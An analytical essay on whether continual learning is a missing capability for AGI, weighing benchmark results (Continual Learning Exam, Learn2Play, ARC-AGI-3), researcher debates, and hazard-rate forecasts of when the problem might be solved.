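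It's hard to say whether a 25% gain is large, because the main results include no human score for comparison and a gain of 100% may be beyond any learner. In the radio domain, for example, the scoring covers 13 channels from the start, but eight of them hardly transmit during the first 30 of 90 scans, so even a perfect learner would lose marks.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people. The researchers wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, such as an office game in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times with frozen weights. Claude Opus 5's score fell by 5 points out of 100 when the harness discarded everything between attempts. Its score rose by 11 points with a full record of earlier attempts in its context, and by 27 in Claude Code. The study tested eleven models, including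 the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The best student's highest score averaged 84.3 across the games, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in a generic harness. Li and colleagues present this as people staying ahead, but they compare the agents with the best of more than twenty players. The top five students averaged 75.1, and the average for all the students can't be higher, so the best agents beat the average student.

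People did learn differently. After a bad round, the top three students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which more often repeated a partly successful strategy. Some agents also remembered what had worked without figuring out why. When the characters and layouts changed between attempts but the rules didn't, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as before. Opus 5 slowed by about a seventh, and Qwen 3.8 Max didn't slow.

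### What a low score on the Continual Learning Exam means

The *Continual Learning Exam* resembles a job more closely than games and database puzzles do. More than fifty professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes matter, then measures one of the bugs, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The weights stay fixed throughout, but the harness keeps its notes from one task to the next.

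The test covered 17 combinations of four harnesses and eleven models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and five models from Chinese companies. Opus 5 in Claude Code did best. With feedback and one chance to revise failed work, it passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). The median benefit of feedback and revision across all combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

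The scoring would produce low figures even for a worker with no trouble learning, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that agents can't learn on the job. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. One failed level ends the task, and all later levels count as failed. The table compares the best system with an imaginary worker who never forgets anything and gets each item right 99% of the time at every level. The comparison assumes that errors are independent and that every task has the average number of items.

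| Level | Average checklist items | Tasks in which Opus 5 passed this level | Tasks in which the imaginary worker would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 85.8% | 83% |
| 2 | 22 | 56.7% | 66% |
| 3 | 26 | 39.2% | 51% |
| 4 | 31 | 33.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 37 | 23.3% | 26% |
| All levels | | 47.7% | 53% |

An error rate of 1% is therefore enough to produce scores close to those of the best system. Opus 5 may still have learned poorly. Its pass rate falls faster than the imaginary worker's at the second level, where earlier work in the same role first becomes useful, and some of the difference may come from a failure to carry knowledge forward. The second assignment may also simply be harder. A human score would help to separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues report none.

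The 5.3 points don't measure lasting learning either, because a second attempt at the same assignment would help even a system that remembered nothing afterwards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the value of retained knowledge would take a matching run in which the harness starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Continual Learning Bench makes that comparison, so it gives better evidence about learning even though it is smaller.

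The harness also makes a large difference. The six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. The Exam's scores therefore measure the model and harness together, and a low score may reflect bad note-keeping software as much as a limit of the model. Newer models weren't always better. With the same harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels, while its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed 33.7%.

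*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) similarly finds that agents in five domains generally benefit from doing tasks in sequence but struggle to turn experience into skills they can use elsewhere. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies the same question in agents that run machine-learning experiments.

The gap premise is therefore clearly true in the strict sense and partly true in the broad one. Agents with frozen weights now improve over a handful of attempts or a few dozen related problems, sometimes about as much as people do. None of these tests covers months in the same job, which is what most people have in mind when they say AI can't learn from experience. The tests also leave out methods that change the weights, so they don't show how well those methods would work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

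### How much memory the AGI score requires

Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated-adult definition is the easiest one for testing whether AGI requires continual learning, because it assigns points to memory. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and long-term memory storage accounts for ten of the 43 missing points. The other 33 include seven for speed and six each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing. By a simple count of points, continual learning made up less than a quarter of the shortfall.

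Khoja forecasts a score above 95. A system without memory can reach at most 90, so even a system that was perfect at everything else would need more than half of the ten memory points. But Khoja and Hiscott also say a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, and by that standard a system with no memory would score zero. The table shows the total for a system with full marks on the other nine abilities under three ways of combining the scores. The middle one is the geometric mean, a special case of the averages in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*.

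| Memory score (out of 100) | Plain average | Geometric mean | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 50 |
| 60 | 96 | 95 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The plain average and the geometric mean differ greatly when memory is at zero but hardly at all once it reaches 50. So the choice between them hardly matters once a system has even a mediocre memory. Memory is then still decisive only under the strict weakest-link rule.

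Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because they let other abilities make up for a total lack of memory. He doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, so their view of what AGI needs is stricter than their formula. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its worst parts, and warn that a system scoring 90 with no memory would have a kind of amnesia. For that reason, they recommend publishing all ten scores.

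Khoja's threshold also does not strictly require the kind of learning Patel finds most lacking, because of how the ten memory points are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues give four to associative memory, which includes applying a user's corrections without a reminder and carrying out a newly taught procedure. Three go to meaningful memory, such as recalling how the draft of a novel ended, and three to verbatim memory, such as repeating a grocery list. A system with full marks on meaningful and verbatim memory and on the other nine abilities would score 96 and pass the threshold, even if it could not learn to format a balance sheet the way its boss had explained.

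A system could plausibly earn the six points for meaningful and verbatim memory by storing notes, since a file can hold something like a grocery list. It is less clear whether graders should allow this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long contexts and external search as "capability contortions", in which a system uses strength in one area to hide weakness in another. The zero is GPT-5's score as of October 2025, and later agents would probably score above zero if graders counted what their harnesses store.

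### Can long contexts and notes stand in for learning?

Some people think AGI doesn't need a separate solution to continual learning because the substitutes will be good enough. In Transformer, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes that continued scaling will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models at roughly their current level would transform the world without continual learning. He could be right even if AGI needs continual learning, because a technology can have enormous effects without matching people at everything.

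Khoja and Hiscott reply that a long context can't replace memory over weeks or months, partly because it would fill up. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or word fragments, which Transformer puts at roughly 25 novels. Someone whose job produced one novel's worth of text a week would fill that in just under six months, and video would fill it much sooner. Patel's test for on-the-job learning is whether an AI video editor understands his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. A long context also costs more to use, because the model has to process all of it again, and the model can fail to pick out what matters in it.

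The usual answer is to condense old material into a summary. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that summaries lose the detail that makes experience valuable. When he worked with Claude Code, it often undid hard-won improvements because the session summary left out the reasons for them. He expects the problem to be worse outside programming, where less of the work is already text.

The benchmarks partly support him. On Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 7.8% when it kept its own notes. Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% and 18.2%, respectively. In one of Li and colleagues' games, a harness that turns experience into written rules produced a rule against trying many combinations of ingredients after just one had failed, and the rule excluded a combination that would have worked. A model with the original record can check it and find that the rule was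 based on a single failure.

But condensed notes don't always do worse than the full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, yet GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories, as with its full history (20.2% and 20.1%). In the games, two methods that store written lessons helped Opus 5 improve slightly more than the full record did. *ContinualSkillBench* finds little difference on average between keeping the context and maintaining a library of skills.

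Substitutes are harder to build when the full record no longer fits in the model's context window. The harness must then condense the record or search it, and searching seems more promising. In Li and colleagues' games, Opus 5 improved by 21 points in a harness that let it decide when to look back at earlier feedback, and by at most 12 points with the methods that followed preset steps. That harness also let it run calculations and check its plans, so the larger gain can't be attributed to better memory alone. The games were also short enough that searching the record was easy.

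None of this addresses Patel's point about knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. A searchable archive of every past episode might help, but an agent would still have to form the judgment again each time it opened the archive. Changing the weights seems better suited to this kind of skill. Ryan Greenblatt, in his reply to Patel, thinks ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples from one job) with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for the podcast tasks Patel describes, and that companies haven't made it easy to use. The *AI 2027* co-author who also replied expects a gradual path, in which companies fine-tune models on workplace data every week and later every day. If that worked, retraining a model would differ from learning on the job only in how often the model was updated.

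Greenblatt also thinks that in most useful work, agents usually fail for reasons other than a lack of learning, such as confusion or poor execution. The Exam gives this view some support, since the median system failed the first assignment in 37.5% of tasks, before it had any earlier work in that role to learn from. The best system failed it in 17 of the 120 tasks. Failing the first assignment means the later levels count as failed too, so those 17 tasks account for 85 of the 314 levels it didn't pass.

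If they keep working over months, good notes and frequent retraining may therefore be enough to meet the economic definition of AGI, but probably not Bouchard's, which requires fast learning.

The strict and broad senses of continual learning also lead to different overall judgments. In the strict sense, someone might be 98% sure that current models can't learn by changing their own weights in use, but give only a 30% chance that AGI requires this. The probability that the capability is both missing and necessary is then about 29%. In the broad sense, the same person might be 75% sure that current systems can't learn a job over several months by any method, and 85% sure that AGI must be able to. The combined probability is then about 64%, even though the first premise is less certain. The broad sense makes the stronger argument, but it also gives researchers more ways to remove the obstacle,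 since any method of learning the job would count.

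## Does the missing capability need a new idea?

Most AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI. But AGI could need more than scaling without needing a rare discovery. For example, OpenAI built the first reasoning models in 2024 largely from known techniques, and those models still changed what AI could do. The novelty premise therefore depends mainly on how big the missing idea is.

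### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI by size. "Business-as-usual" work improves existing methods step by step. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as pretrained Transformers did. (Pretraining teaches a network to predict huge amounts of text before it gets any more specific training.)

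| Size of advance | Example | Missing abilities they put here | Illustrative chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Yearly gains in speed and cost | Visual reasoning, world modelling, hearing, speed, visual working memory, avoiding hallucination | 90% |
| Standard breakthrough | The first reasoning models | Continual learning | 60% |
| Paradigm shift | Pretrained Transformers | None | 20% |

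The figures in the last column are invented to show how much the sorting matters. Suppose one forecaster is 80% sure that continual learning needs a standard breakthrough, and gives 10% each to ordinary work and a paradigm shift. Their chance of a solution within five years is 0.10 × 90% + 0.80 × 60% + 0.10 × 20%, or 59%. A second forecaster could agree with the first about every test result but put 70% on a paradigm shift, 25% on a standard breakthrough and 5% on ordinary work, which gives about 34%.

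Khoja and Hiscott have much better evidence for some of their classifications than for others. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%. The human average is 88.9%, which models would reach about ten months later at that rate. On SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of questions, but Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often, so at least one company already knew how to reduce the problem.

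World modelling showed no rising trend, and no company was clearly ahead. On IntPhys 2, a Meta test in which models judge whether the events in videos are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to be enough, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That may be true, but it is a much weaker reason than a steady trend would be.

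Their categories also describe how much an advance changes the field, not how long it takes to find. Researchers can overlook a modest trick for years or find an important idea early. Someone who classifies an obstacle correctly still has to estimate how long solving it will take.

### Learning from few examples

The usual argument for a new idea starts with how much data AI needs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* uses driving as an example. Its author needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner would have covered 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. That ratio overstates how much more practice the cars needed, because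 they kept adding miles long after they could drive.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was among the first projects to show the power of scale. He now says the "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Rich Sutton has also sided with critics of language models. In a public message quoted by R&D World, he praised Gary Marcus for arguing early and well that these models have limits.

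Sutton's message is weak evidence against scaling in general, though it suggests he thinks companies are scaling the wrong thing. R&D World treats the message as a reversal, because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking. But language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and someone could consistently accept the essay's argument and also think a system should use computation to learn from its own experience.

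Dwarkesh Patel sees a similar weakness in how companies prepare models for work. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to older expert systems, which were programs made of rules that specialists dictated. Companies now spend billions of dollars on doctors and other experts who write questions and show their reasoning. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use, and Patel thinks that if models will soon learn on the job too, all this training is pointless, while if they won't, AGI isn't close.

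Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was an immune cell called a macrophage or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, so it would need its own training run, and then another for the next small task, whereas a human assistant needs only a few corrections.

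Patel's either/or is less strict than it looks. A company that expected to solve continual learning in 2029 would still want to sell a model that can use Excel in 2026, so we can infer little about its long-term expectations from its spending. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once and share the skill with every copy. His argument is strongest for skills specific to one workplace, because no developer can teach those in advance.

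A reader's comment on the essay accepts the gap in data efficiency but questions how much it matters. The reader argues that even if AI needed a thousand times more data than a person, tens of thousands of copies at work could collect it, notice which skills customers found missing and build the training themselves. The system might then learn a new job faster than a person. The reader concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because the copies couldn't practise in a thousand real wars.

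### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that a new idea is needed because predicting text, however well, doesn't teach a model how the world works. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture compresses visual input into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. When a cup falls off a table, for instance, such a system could predict roughly where the cup will land and ignore the pattern on the wallpaper. An agent with a model like this could simulate actions before choosing one. According to Transformer, a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the idea, moved objects it had never seen, but such simulation still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

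Watching may not be enough either. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. According to its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, a system that only watches typically learns which things go together, while one that acts can test what causes what (AAAI, 2025). A body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes, however, according to the chapter, and researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks for a robot with human-level performance.

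The IntPhys 2 results are a poor guide to today's systems because they come from models available in October 2025. Some newer evidence comes from games. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a newer model, played an unfamiliar maze game in a harness that let it run code. Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened.

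Astra therefore built a working model of a small world, which counts against the view that a language model can't do this at all. Physical scenes are much harder. The maze follows fixed rules, and nothing in it behaves like spilled water or a slippery floor. OpenAI's own tests on these games also gave the models each frame as text, so they didn't test visual perception, which may be a separate problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, when the puzzles were described in writing instead of shown as pictures.

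### What AI researchers told AAAI

AAAI also surveyed its members and the wider community for the report and got 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. On AGI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. The Decoder covered this under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the survey question covered all current AI approaches.

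The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the topic to choose it.

A more serious problem is that the answer doesn't show how big an idea respondents had in mind. Khoja thinks AGI needs one standard breakthrough, so he could have joined the 76% while giving even odds of AGI by the end of 2028. Someone who expects several paradigm shifts over fifty years would have given the same answer. The survey is good evidence that many researchers accept the novelty premise in its weakest form, but it can't support a late date without another question about how big the missing ideas are.

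Among respondents who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. AAAI's panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when models trained to reason at length were still new, so respondents could hardly have taken account of what those models did later.

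### The ARC-AGI record

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar from little evidence. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% that December. The best models have since come close to a perfect score. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same kind.

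ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. It scores an AI on each level by comparing its number of actions with the median among the people who finished, so a system that finds the answer by trying everything scores badly.

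In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.16% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. But the same models did far better when the harness gave them more help with memory.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness with better memory | Who ran the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
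| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents, which sells the idea of its own harness |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then turned on two settings it already uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score nearly tripled, although the model hadn't changed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

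Astra's 99.9% comes from a similar change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the helpful harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The figure in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is the company's own claim. Independent confirmation would show the same effect in another company's model.

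Much of what looked like a missing ability to learn within a single game was therefore a memory problem that ordinary engineering could fix. With the better harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even on games it could solve.

ARC Prize still thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. Astra clearly isn't as good at that. But the human testers never played under those conditions, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would probably do badly too.

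Within the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. It is harder to tell what produced this gain, because the scores don't show whether OpenAI mostly scaled up its training or found a better method. They also don't mean that Astra needs as little data as a person overall, because it had already trained on an enormous amount of text before it played the games. Learning a game in a few hundred moves is also different from learning a job over a year. ARC Prize says the games are closed-ended and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

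### Were reasoning models a new idea?

To train a reasoning model, a developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes long attempts at each problem, and the developer trains it to reason more like the attempts that reached the right answer. Abram Demski describes this method in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Both work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

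Before reasoning models, researchers had studied reinforcement learning for decades and already knew that language models often did better when asked to think step by step. People who expect AGI soon see reasoning models as a continuation of earlier progress, because a company removed what many had seen as a basic limitation by adding computation to known methods. Sceptics conclude from the same history that scaling up pretraining wasn't enough, because developers had to change the training method to get these results.

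They can both be right, because whether a method counts as "known" depends on the date. In 2023, companies still had to work out how to train models to reason, but by 2025 they could scale that training. Closing the gap took a change of method, which supports the novelty premise, but the change came quickly, which weakens the duration premise.

Demski puts most weight on how quickly companies have changed methods. He counts two large changes in four years: training on human feedback, which produced ChatGPT in November 2022, and the reasoning models of September 2024. He takes this as evidence that companies will change methods again when the existing ones stop producing improvements.

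One reason to expect another change of method is that reinforcement learning may scale badly. Patel complains that people point to pretraining, whose gains followed a regular trend, to predict gains from reinforcement learning, which has no such public trend. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning computation. Ord inferred this from a few charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models, so it may not hold for later training methods. If it does hold, companies will need a more efficient method well before they can afford that much computation.

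### Have researchers already found the main ideas?

Demski and Benson-Tilsen agree about much of the evidence. Both think the models of 2025 did badly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people do, and did much less with their knowledge than a person who knew the same things could. Demski still gave about even odds or better to very powerful AI by 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead there. By very powerful AI they mean something stronger than AGI, an AI that can do almost anything better than people, but their disagreement about whether new ideas are needed applies to AGI as well.

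Benson-Tilsen thinks a powerful mind needs several deep algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of these ideas, so he thinks a forecast should spread the probability of AGI's arrival over a long period. Demski accepts that AGI needs ideas but expects them to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does. He points out that the steel argument would also make bridges seem far off, even though engineers build them on purpose.

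Benson-Tilsen's best reason for thinking the ideas are hard to find is a comparison with evolution. Evolution acts on how the whole organism turns out, so it can select a genetic change that slightly alters how a brain learns, even if the benefit appears only after twenty years of life. AI training mostly gives feedback on short tasks, so it is good at improving skills that show results within minutes or hours, and poor at producing a way of learning whose benefits take years to appear. Developers can train on longer tasks, but a task that takes a month gives only one result a month.

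He also doubts that models can pick up the missing skills from text, because people rarely write down how they think. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts and half-formed hunches that led to it. Demski answers that the limit depends on the training method. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write in large quantities. With human feedback, it can approach the best answers people can recognise. When a computer checks the answers, the limit is whatever can be tested, which can be well beyond human performance. The model also makes its own failed attempts during this training, so it doesn't need a record of other people's.

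Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about the evidence on data efficiency. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. By changing the architecture and training repeatedly on the same data, they have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Demski had thought Transformers might be incapable of this, and he now suspects that a better-funded effort could reach GPT-4's level. Benson-Tilsen replies that the BabyLM models are much worse than the best models. The result shows that Transformers can learn basic language from human amounts of data, but BabyLM hasn't tested whether the approach works at larger scale, which is what the two disagree about.

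Benson-Tilsen accuses optimists of a "missing update". When a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought. He says they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence. Demski concedes part of this, since language models talk more fluently than he expected while understanding less. But he worries that critics can always redefine the essential part of intelligence as whatever AI hasn't done yet.

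Mateusz, another participant in their debate, suggested that even if researchers can fix each weakness someone names, they should expect others that nobody has named. Demski replied that AI researchers can keep trying after each failure. If so, unknown weaknesses may slow progress without stopping it, unless fixing one requires the kind of insight that Benson-Tilsen thinks most people never have.

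Demski thinks he and Benson-Tilsen disagree about whether current methods will meet two requirements for reaching a powerful mind. The networks must be able to represent "the important stuff", and training must be able to select it. Demski expects both soon, through what he calls "more of the same", and Benson-Tilsen expects neither. Demski says his median forecast moves between single-digit years and decades depending on whom he has been talking to, so the evidence available in 2025 evidently left a lot of room for judgment.

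Some of that evidence is now out of date. Demski complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually had a basic logical error hidden in it. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to track objects and plan its moves. Both results favour Demski, because memorisation does not easily explain them.

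Benson-Tilsen could still reply that a proof can combine existing concepts, and that a shorthand for a puzzle is far from a new scientific concept. His case would be stronger if he said in advance which task requires a new concept. Demski asked him for such a prediction and suggested a test of new analogies, perhaps similar to ARC-AGI.

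## How long does one unsolved research problem take?

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989, so at least part of the continual learning problem has been open for 37 years. If continual learning needs a new idea, the estimated chance of a solution within the next five years ranges from 3% to 71%, depending on how a forecaster uses that history. A forecaster who relies on the duration premise therefore has to justify their choice of method.

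### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per year that researchers solve a problem that is still open. If it has a constant value *h*, the chance of a solution within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ

At a hazard rate of 5% a year, an unsolved problem has a 23% chance of being solved within five years and a 40% chance within ten, and the median wait is between 13 and 14 years.

A problem's age matters to a forecast because nobody knows the problem's hazard rate, and past failure is evidence about it. If the rate were known and never changed, a problem that had been open for fifty years would be as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday. Suppose instead that a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, or hard, with a rate of 1%. The chance of a solution in the first year is then 10.5%. Only 11% of easy problems would still be unsolved after ten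 years of work, compared with 90% of hard ones. So if ten years pass without a solution, the problem is probably hard, and the chance of solving it in the following year drops to 3%.

### What the age of a problem implies

A simple rule covers the case in which a forecaster knows only how long a problem has been open. If it has been open for *T* years, the chance that researchers solve it in the next *t* years is

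*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The rule assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the time a problem stays unsolved. Continual learning has been an open problem for 37 years. If researchers solve it within the next five, it will have been open for at most 42 years, and at least 37/42 of that time, or 88%, has already passed. Under the rule, the chance of this is 5/42, or 12%. The chance of a solution rises to 21% within ten years and doesn't reach 50% until 2063.

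*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts from a rule closely related to this one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer starts by treating every possible daily chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on each observation. Davidson applies this to AGI, counting each year from the founding of the field in 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success in the following 16 years, the same as *t* / (*T* + *t*).

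Davidson then rejects the result, because the same starting point implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/*N*. With his preferred settings, the formula becomes

*t* / (*T* + *t* + *N* − 1)

which is like adding *N* − 1 years of failure before anyone began. His central value for AGI is *N* = 300, which lowers the 20% to 4%. A single problem should usually be easier than AGI as a whole. If someone in 1989 had given continual learning an even chance of a solution within 19 years, *N* would be 20, and the chance within the next five years would be 5/61, or 8%.

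The rule's estimate also depends on the start date. Dating continual learning from 1956, when the founders of AI already wanted machines that learn, gives a 7% chance of a solution in the next five years. Starting in November 2022, when ChatGPT gave companies a product that would obviously benefit from continual learning, gives 56%. The rule applies only to someone who knows nothing else about the problem. An engineer with a promising prototype should give the prototype more weight than the number of years since 1989.

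### Counting research instead of years

The rule treats 1995 and 2026 as equal attempts, although far more people now work on AI. Suppose research effort on continual learning has grown at a continuous rate of 25% a year, so that it doubles about every 2.8 years. All the work ever done on the problem then adds up to only four years of work at today's rate (1 / 0.25). If the growth continues, the next five years will add almost ten more:

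4 × (e^1.25 − 1) ≈ 10

With these amounts of effort in place of years, the rule gives 10 / (4 + 10), or about 71%. The problem's age now hardly affects the result, because so little of the work happened in the early years. The figure would be almost the same if researchers had started in 1956.

The 25% growth rate is an assumption, and fairly high for the field as a whole. Davidson reviewed estimates for AI research ranging from 3% to 21% a year and preferred 11%, based on twenty years of peer-reviewed papers. At 11%, the chance within five years is about 42%.

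The calculation also assumes that every hour of research has the same chance of success, however many hours came before. Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in total research hours as one attempt. He argues that ideas become harder to find, because the number of researchers kept growing across the twentieth century while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly steady. If effort grows at a constant percentage, his method counts the same number of attempts every year. The next five years then contain no more attempts than any earlier five, and the chance of a solution goes back to 12%.

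Two forecasters who agree about how fast research is growing can therefore give 71% and 12% for the same problem, because they disagree about whether the ten-thousandth researcher adds as much as the hundredth. For continual learning, 71% is probably too high, since many companies try the same ideas at the same time. But 12% may be too low if the best ideas need experiments on large models, which nobody could run before about 2020.

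### If growth stops around 2030

Effort can't grow by a quarter every year forever. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that growth in the resources behind AI progress would run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. He thought the largest technology companies could afford training runs of around $10 billion, but another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions. AI chips would use over 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need over 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could perhaps produce five times more without much trouble, but fifty times more would be very hard. Todd also expected a shortage of researchers. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and few companies can repeat a tenfold expansion.

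He concluded that progress will slow unless AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to pay for its own growth or do much of the research itself. He considered the two outcomes about equally likely, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

The table applies this to continual learning. "Growth stops in four years" means that effort grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year until the end of 2030 and then stays level.

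| What counts as an attempt | Growth in effort | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | Makes no difference | 12% | 21% |
| An hour of research | Continues | 71% | 92% |
| An hour of research | Stops in four years | 71% | 85% |
| An hour of research | Stops today | 56% | 71% |
| A 1% increase in all research so far | Continues | 12% | 21% |
| A 1% increase in all research so far | Stops in four years | 12% | 17% |
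| A 1% increase in all research so far | Stops today | 8% | 12% |

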